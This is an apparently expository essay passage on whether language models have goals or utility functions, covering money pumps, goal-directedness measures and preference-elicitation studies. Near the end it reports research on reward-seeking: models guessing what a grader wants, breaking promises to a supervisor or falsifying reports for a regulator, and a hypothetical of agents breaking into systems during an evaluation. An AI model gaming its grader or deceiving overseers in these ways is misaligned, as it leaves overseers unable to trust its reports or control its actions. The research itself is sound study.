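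Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, drew the opposite conclusion from the analogy. If someone proved that the best way to treat casualties always involves giving each patient a number with these properties, he argued, that would be a major advance, even if the proof took the notion of damage for granted. Ngo agreed that such a number could help doctors decide whom to treat first, and thought utilities were useful to economists in a similar way. But he objected to using utilities to reason about how an AI works inside. His objection seems right for language models, because a utility function might summarize which options a model picks without giving us any information about the computations that produce those choices.

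In a response to Shah, Fernandez offered a way to tell real maximizers from trivial ones. He proposed that a system is goal-directed if the most efficient way to predict it is to model it as maximizing expected utility. To predict a robot that only twitches, we could write a program that prints "twitch" repeatedly, or one that models the whole world, gives a utility of 1 to the consequences of the actual twitches, and then searches for the best action. The second program would be much longer and no more accurate. But we can predict a chess program's moves much more easily by asking what would help it win than by working through its code by hand.

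Shah objected that some of his relatives predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want things, yet they have no reason to fear that the laptops will take over. This is a good objection to a definition based on what is easiest for a particular observer. It is weaker against Fernandez's other version, which uses the shortest program that predicts the system, because that program doesn't depend on how much the relatives know about computers. Its length depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed number of characters.

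### Training that grades outcomes

In a later exchange under Shah's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays did much to popularize coherence arguments, objected that Shah had missed how the argument works. He argued that although someone can always claim an agent wanted its exact history of trades, almost any reinforcement learning environment that grades later outcomes will score circular strategies poorly. Training will therefore tend to produce systems that act as if they had ranked preferences, as evolution has done with animals.

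Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, answered that this argument has two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, for some reason that still has to be given. The second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will act like a utility maximizer, with dangerous results. Byrnes thought training on outcomes was a good reason for the first part, particularly since developers now train models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. But that reason is a prediction about what developers will do and what training will produce, and he did not think coherence theorems could replace it.

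Byrnes gave the example of a pretend stock market in a high-school class where the students don't care about their pretend money and only want the prices to show their favorite numbers. Easy profits would be everywhere, and nobody would take them. Another commenter replied that those students would soon run out of money, leaving the market to anyone who traded consistently. That is true if someone in the class wants to make a profit, but otherwise the easy profits remain.

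Byrnes is right about what the argument depends on, but Yudkowsky's prediction still has content because it could turn out to be false. A model graded on its answers to mathematics problems loses marks if it switches back and forth between two methods until it runs out of space, so training should reduce this switching. The prediction is limited, however, because the grades don't reward consistency in matters that never affect them.

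### A language model that chooses in a circle

Suppose a city asks a language model how to spend some money, using three separate prompts that each offer two options. The model picks a park over a library with probability 0.7, a library over a bus route with probability 0.7, and a bus route over a park with probability 0.7. The order in which a prompt lists the options doesn't affect these probabilities.

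These choices form a cycle, so no ranking of the three projects fits them. Supposing that the model draws a new ranking at random for each prompt doesn't explain them either. Any ranking satisfies at most two of the three comparisons, so with random rankings the three probabilities can add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 2.1. If each probability were 0.65, the total would be 1.95, and random rankings could explain the choices.

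The log-probability reward fits the model perfectly all the same.

| Prompt | Reward for the likelier answer | Reward for the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Park or library? | Park: −0.36 | Library: −1.20 |
| Library or bus route? | Library: −0.36 | Bus route: −1.20 |
| Bus route or park? | Bus route: −0.36 | Park: −1.20 |

With an entropy bonus of weight one, the model is the only optimum on each prompt. The park's reward is −0.36 in one row and −1.20 in another, which is possible because the reward depends on both the prompt and the response. A reward that depended only on the project would have to be the same in both rows. The likelier answer leads by 0.85 in every row, so the three leads add up to 2.54, but they would have to add up to zero if the reward depended only on the project. Adding a constant to the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the leads or their total.

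The model therefore maximizes a reward even though its choices between projects are incoherent, and only the incoherence tells us anything about it.

We can also turn the choices into a money pump. Suppose the city's software lets the model hold one project and repeatedly offers to swap it, for a penny, for the one the model usually chooses over it. Each offer comes in a new prompt, and the penny doesn't affect the model's choice probabilities. Out of 300 offers, the model accepts about 210, going around the cycle about 70 times and losing about $2.10. An agent with a fixed ranking would accept at most two offers.

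But the circular preferences cause only part of the loss. A model with no circular preferences that picked at random would accept about 150 offers and lose $1.50, because its choices don't depend on the penny or on what it has already given up. Thornley's rule would prevent the loss, but following it requires a record of the options the agent has turned down. A model that gets each offer in a new prompt has no such record. If the software included the earlier trades in the prompt, the same model might well detect the pattern and refuse.

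### Coherent about what it outputs

The LessWrong writer porby considers what a system like this would do if it became more coherent. He starts from an idealized predictor, a model that has learned only to use its input to narrow its predictions. It will predict a story in which someone gains money as readily as one in which someone loses it, so it has no coherent preferences over states of the world. But its behavior does fit some utility function over its outputs, given its inputs, so porby counts it as coherent.

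We can write down such a function without an entropy bonus if we treat the whole distribution q as the predictor's output. Let the utility of q be log q(y) when the text turns out to be y. If the predictor believes that the texts have probabilities p, the expected utility of q is

Σ p(y) log q(y)

and Gibbs' inequality implies that this is highest when q equals p. The predictor's best choice is to report what it believes. However, we can do this for any language model by taking its output as its beliefs. In this sense the model that chose in a circle is coherent too, so the word excludes nothing.

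porby then asks how an agent with circular preferences over states of the world might repair them. Its own preferences do not favor any particular repair, since they are what conflicts. One option is to make the preferences depend on the input. The model above could prefer the park when the alternative is a library and the bus route when the alternative is a park. Its behavior would stay exactly the same, and a trader could still take its pennies. As porby jokes in a footnote, "secretly it likes getting money pumped". This is Dreier's redescription of the apple and the pear, except that here the agent adopts the new description itself.

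porby thinks a person could not easily do this, because people have many preferences about the world that depend on one another. For a model trained on prediction, whose behavior already depends on its input in this way, he expects it to be the simplest route to coherence. Caring about the world would bring the model into conflict with its many existing habits of prediction.

These claims could be false, unlike the claim that a utility function exists. For example, a model might be asked whether a bank will fail, when depositors will act on its answer. Either answer could be accurate, because the depositors' response might make it true. porby's ideal predictor would not let a preference for one outcome decide its answer. If a real model consistently gave whichever answer brought about a certain kind of world, it would not be an ideal predictor, even though a utility function over its outputs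 would fit it just as well.

porby also concedes that a repair that leaves behavior unchanged leaves the losses unchanged. Agents that keep their resources tend to survive, or at least to control more of their surroundings, so competition favors agents that are coherent about states of the world. In the city example, an official who noticed the missing pennies would probably replace the model with one that stopped after two trades. The official could also keep the model and change the software around it, for instance by adding a record of past trades. porby warns that selection can act on this outer system as well, so that the whole becomes an effective pursuer of outcomes while the model inside remains a pure predictor.

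## What would make a claim about a language model's reward testable?

A base model's behavior maximizes some reward whether or not the model has goals, so finding such a reward is not evidence for or against the model having goals. Someone who thought there was a 10 percent chance that the model had goals should still think so after the finding.

We learn something from a claim about a language model's reward only if the claim would be false for some models. We can make such a claim by restricting what the reward depends on, or by predicting what the model will do when we change its situation. Some of the resulting tests work on any language model, while others make sense only for models trained by reinforcement learning.

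### Limit what the reward may depend on

The vacuous rewards in earlier sections all depend on the model's own actions. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, avoid this by applying their definition of goal-directedness to a variable chosen in advance, such as whether a mouse gets a piece of cheese. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), scores how well a utility of that variable predicts the system's actions. For one choice among n actions and a utility function U, it is

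MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[ log π_β(a) − log(1/n) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy. The predicted policy π_β gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βU(a)), where U(a) is the average utility that follows from action a. These predicted policies are the entropy-regularized optima of earlier sections, with β equal to 1/λ. The measure uses whichever β predicts best, so an agent that often chooses worse actions can still count as goal-directed. Subtracting log(1/n) compares the prediction with a random guess. If the system makes several choices, the measure sums their scores.

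Suppose the cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse goes toward it 80 percent of the time. With the best β, the predicted policy also does so 80 percent of the time, and the average log-probability of its predictions is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moved at random would score zero.

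Because β can be negative, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish a maximizer from Armstrong and Mindermann's minimizer, but it does distinguish both from a mouse that ignores the cheese.

If we let the utility depend on the prompt and the response, the measure stops being about goals. We can then choose U = log π and β = 1, which makes the predicted policy equal to the actual one. By Gibbs' inequality, no other prediction does better, so the score is

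MEG(π) = log n − H(π)

The number of options is fixed, so the score depends only on the entropy. The toy model scores 1.10 − 1.03 = 0.07, its fine-tuned version scores 0.46, and a model that always gives the same answer scores 1.10, whatever that answer is. MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own output would not be very insightful.

The formula also limits how high a model can score. A utility defined over anything the text causes still yields only a prediction of the text, and no prediction can do better than the model's own probabilities, so the toy model can't score above 0.07 for any variable.

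A testable claim about a language model's reward needs a variable outside the text. For example, someone might claim that a forecasting model words its forecasts to make users carry umbrellas. The claim would fail if a utility that depends only on whether users carry umbrellas predicted the forecasts no better than chance. We could run this test on a base model or a tuned one, but we would need to know how users respond to forecasts that the model rarely gives. The variable can also be something that the text describes. The model whose choices among city projects formed a circle scores zero if the utility depends only on the project, but 0.08 per choice if the utility may also depend on the prompt.

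A score of zero counts against a claim about one variable, but it does not show that the system has no goals, because the researcher may have picked the wrong variable.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid world, where an agent must reach a goal beside a cliff while wind sometimes blows it off course. They computed one score for the reward that defined the task and another for a utility that a neural network fitted to the agent's behavior. In one experiment, they enlarged the goal region while keeping the agent optimal.

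| Squares in the goal region | Score for the task's reward | Score for the fitted utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When a goal includes more squares, more policies do well, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for that goal. The fitted score stays high because the agent heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than one that rewards all the goal squares.

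In the other experiment, the agent made some of its moves at random. With 10 percent random moves, it scored 2.4 for the task's reward and 26.1 for the fitted utility. With 90 percent, both scores were below 0.1. The gap at 10 percent was large even though the agent's nonrandom moves were optimal for the task's reward, so the utility that best predicts a system may not be the one its designers had in mind.

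Rajcic and Søgaard later argued that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that researchers should instead study how goal-directed behavior emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. They are right that the score depends on the researcher's choices. But once the researcher has made those choices, the score can still come out low, which is enough to make the claim testable.

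MacDermott and colleagues mention penalizing complex utility functions as another way to exclude those built to fit the behavior. A claim would then fail if only a very complicated function fit.

### One utility for many prompts

*Utility Engineering* (2025) restricts the utility in a different way, by giving each outcome the same utility in every prompt. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%." They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options. They then fitted a utility with a mean μ and a variance σ² to each outcome, so that

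P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fit uses 1,000 numbers, but 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. The log-probability reward has separate numbers for every pair, so it can fit any set of answers. This utility can fail to fit.

One possible failure is a cycle of preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all triples would form cycles, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. For the largest models, the rate was below 1 percent. The fitted utilities also predicted answers left out of the fit, more accurately for larger models.

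The finding that larger models treat some states as means to later rewards comes from 20 scenarios. In each, two starting states led to a good or a bad final state with different probabilities. Larger models' utilities for the starting states were closer than smaller models' to what a reward on the final states would imply. When Mazeika and colleagues made the probabilities unrealistic, for instance by having hard work reduce the chance of promotion, the match was much worse. On open-ended questions, even the largest models picked their highest-rated option only a little more than 60 percent of the time.

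The main experiments used chat and instruction-tuned models, so they give little evidence about base models. The method also removes one kind of inconsistency before testing for others. Some models answer "A" whichever outcome comes first, and averaging over both orders records this as indifference. Mazeika and colleagues defend the averaging by showing that the averaged answers fit a utility function much better. This is reasonable for finding the model's ranking, but a user who asks only once gets an answer affected by the order of the options.

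Critics doubt that such answers reflect stable preferences. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of lives in different countries, using GPT-4o and 11 countries. The model favored some countries over others on a four-point scale that forced a choice, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. But it chose "No preference" for every pair when the scale had five points and a neutral option.

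They also gave five models 180 survey questions, varying only the order of the answer options or whether the model answered with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. In a simulated hiring task, asking a model to explain its reasoning before rating two cover letters changed which letters it favored.

Mazeika and colleagues had tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typos, rephrasing the question, changing the option labels and putting the question after long software logs. Under each change, the utilities remained highly correlated with the originals. These results are compatible with those of Khan and colleagues, who changed the kind of answer the model could give, because the earlier checks all kept the forced choice between two outcomes. The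 claim that GPT-4o has one utility for forced choices survives the criticism, but the broader claim that it values some nationalities above others does not, unless someone can explain why a neutral option makes the difference disappear. One possible explanation is that developers trained the model to say it values everyone equally.

Newer models may be more consistent in some areas. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) compared models' answers to a risk-taking survey with their responses to dilemmas. The main results held across three versions of the prompt and were stronger when the models reasoned more.

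### Do choices shift when their consequences change?

A utility function that fits a model's answers may have no influence on its behavior elsewhere. One way to test this is to change the consequences of the model's choices.

Suppose that whenever the toy model starts with "mostly", the software around it takes over and adds "wet". If the model picks each token for that token's own log-probability, it should still start with "mostly" 80 percent of the time. If it maximizes the log-probability of the finished text plus entropy, "mostly" now leads only to B, which has a reward of −1.20, while "cold" still has a reward of −1.61. The best policy then starts with "mostly" 60 percent of the time.

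| What follows "mostly" | "Mostly" if only the next token counts | "Mostly" if the finished text counts |
|---|---|---|
| The model chooses | 80% | 80% |
| The software always adds "dry" | 80% | 71% |
| The software always adds "wet" | 80% | 60% |

Even forcing "dry" lowers the figure, because the model loses the entropy bonus for its later choice. A far-sighted agent rewarded at every token would shift by the same amounts, because each text's total reward is the same either way. So the test shows whether a model takes later consequences into account, but not when its reward arrives. Cao and colleagues' result about observing an agent in two settings rests on the same idea.

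We would have to describe the rule in the prompt, because a network with fixed weights can't otherwise detect what the software will do after its next token. But that makes a new prompt, and someone could assign it a new log-probability reward that fits whatever happens. The claim is testable only if whoever makes it fixes the reward for finished texts in advance and keeps it for both prompts. Mentioning "wet" alone might also change the forecast. We could check for this with another prompt that says the same rule applies to other users.

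For a base model, a shift would be hard to interpret, because the model predicts how a document containing such a note would continue, and the document's imagined author might plan ahead. But the lack of a shift would be evidence against the claim that the model chooses its words for the finished text, provided that it had understood the note.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a version of this test on seven instruction-tuned models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices among outcomes, much as Mazeika and colleagues had done, and the utilities predicted new choices with 94 percent accuracy on average. They then told the model that it was competing to write, for example, the best essay, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. They used two prompts that were identical except that one named an outcome the model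 ranked high and the other named an outcome it ranked low. A panel of other language models judged the two texts without knowing which prompt had produced each.

If the models wrote to bring about what they prefer, the texts they wrote for high-ranked outcomes should have won more often. Those texts won 51.2 percent of the comparisons, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6. The models could have done better, because they produced the winning text 76.8 percent of the time when told how important it was to perform well. Neither a larger difference in utility nor letting the models reason before writing helped.

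The result counts strongly against the claim that the models pursue these utilities as goals in any task, though a small effect remains possible. The models may also not have believed the sponsor was real. They wrote worse texts when the sponsor would fund something harmful, so they did not simply ignore the outcome, but this could be because developers train models to respond to harmful requests in particular ways. Zhou and Ackerman also cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences were reflected in their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

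*Value Leakage* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to send money to a named recipient with a tool that always returned an error. The experimenters counted the attempts each model made before stopping. Every model made more attempts for some recipients than for others, and the models tended to persist longer for recipients they said they liked. This is evidence that something like a preference affects effort. But the recipient was part of the task, so a model might persist because of what it associates with the name, regardless of how the money would be used. An experiment that kept the recipient the same and changed only the use of the money could separate these explanations.

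Games with several rounds allow a more detailed test. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had three open models play games in which helping the group can cost the player. Their utility has weights for only a few things, namely the player's own payoff, the partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. Leaving aside occasional random choices, they model the probability of an action as

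(1 − ω) × p_full + ω × p_one

where p_full comes from planning through to the end of the game and p_one from looking one step ahead. They estimate ω together with the preferences, so that a failure to plan does not look like selfishness. A value near one would count against the claim that a model plans ahead.

Preferences fitted to standard questionnaires did not consistently predict choices in the games, but models fitted in one game kept some predictive value in the others. Those predictions could have failed, so their partial success is evidence of something stable across games. However, most of the players had instructions about what to value, such as the environment, so some of the stability may come from following the same instructions in each game.

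### Steps taken only for later gain

A system with a goal often takes steps that are useful only because of what they lead to. porby, whose view of coherence the previous section described, calls a learned tendency to take such steps "instrumentality". For example, a coding agent might save notes that will help it an hour later. If it saved them just as often when the task was about to end, we should doubt that it saves them for the later benefit.

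In *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, porby gives a reason to expect little instrumentality from pure prediction. Pre-training grades each output immediately against the token that actually came next, so a model never has to do one thing now to score later. An agent trained by reinforcement learning on a long task may have to take many steps before it receives any reward, and training then strengthens whatever steps led there. porby adds that grading every token places a huge number of constraints on a predictor, which leaves less room for unwanted goals.

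The toy model shows what a violation would look like. After "mostly", the next token is uncertain, with an entropy of 0.66 nats, while "cold" ends the text and leaves nothing to predict. A model that favored tokens that make the next prediction easier would start with "cold" too often. If it weighted the ease of the next prediction equally with the accuracy of the current one, it would start with "cold" about 33 percent of the time instead of 20. Pre-training discourages this because the training text is already written, so giving "cold" too much probability makes the current prediction worse without making the next token easier to predict.

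Instrumentality would mean changing the choice of word to influence what comes next. We can look for this in base models by comparing their probabilities with the frequencies in text. A consistent excess of easy continuations, beyond what ordinary errors in learning would produce, would count against porby's expectation. Planning in order to predict would not count against it because, as Blondel and colleagues explained, an accurate probability for "mostly" already takes into account all the ways the text could continue.

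porby concedes that the constraints are weaker for inputs unlike the training data. In principle, some process inside the network could predict well in training and pursue its own aims elsewhere. porby thinks that training is unlikely to produce one, since every step toward it would have to improve prediction, but says the area has very little data and asks for experiments.

A commenter made the more practical objection that a model able to imitate a conversation between people could also imitate ten clever people planning together at a thousand times normal speed. With internet access, the imitated group could pursue goals in the world. porby agreed that a predictor with no instrumentality of its own could still cause harm this way.

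The objection also affects how to interpret a positive result. A base model that writes a scheming character will take steps for later gain, but the goal comes from the prompt and should change when the prompt does. Steps that served the same goal across many unrelated prompts and characters would be better evidence that the goal belongs to the model.

Another commenter objected to describing a predictor's training in terms of reward, because in reinforcement learning rewards apply to outcomes. porby answered that designers already add rewards for partial progress and could keep adding them until every output had its own, so the two kinds of training differ in degree. If so, we should not infer instrumentality from the name of the training method. Reinforcement learning gives a model little opportunity to learn instrumentality if the tasks need only one-word answers, but a lot if they take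 hours.

### Acting on what the grader rewards

A model trained by reinforcement learning might learn to pursue reward itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the evaluation organization Apollo Research, calls a model reward-seeking if its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. In one of its examples, a model had to give a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

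Models don't always write down such reasoning, and they may distrust claims in a prompt. Højmark and colleagues therefore change the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. One copy of the model learns that graders reward a certain feature of computer code, while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. The grader gap is the rate at which the first copy uses the feature minus the rate at which the second does:

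grader gap = rate(grader wants it, authority opposes it) − rate(grader opposes it, authority wants it)

If the first copy uses the feature 70 percent of the time and the second 40 percent, the gap is 30 points. A model that always followed the grader's preference would have a gap of 100, and one that always followed the other authority's would have a gap of −100. The documents include the second authority to rule out other explanations. If they said only that graders like a feature, the model might use it more because it inferred that users like it too, or just because the feature came up so often in the documents.

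A gap near zero would count against the claim that a model seeks reward. So would equally large gaps in favor of every authority, which would suggest a general tendency to obey. The log-probability reward, by contrast, fits both copies perfectly because it is defined separately for each copy, from that copy's own log-probabilities.

The researchers applied the test to several checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones. When they compared two authorities without a grader, the gap stayed small and fairly flat. They then tested honesty with a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept the promise much more at the late checkpoint than at the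 early one. A second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports for a regulator, showed the same pattern.

They checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its grading. That version's gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. They also trained three versions, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, each version favored the authority it had learned to please.

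These checks make it plausible that the gap measures what it should. But the unmodified model already had a gap of 33 points, so a positive gap is less informative on its own than a difference in the gap between two models or checkpoints. The test also doesn't show *why* a model follows the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or it might want to avoid modification to protect some other aim, and the definition deliberately covers both. The findings concern the effect of reinforcement learning, so they give no reason to think that a base model seeks reward.

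Inferring motives after an event is harder. Suppose agents in a cybersecurity evaluation break into another company's systems, and investigators conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Developers could test this account by repeating the evaluation in a sealed copy of the environment and telling the agents exactly how the scoring works. If the account is correct, the agents should attempt far fewer break-ins. If they attempt just as many, they probably had some other motive.
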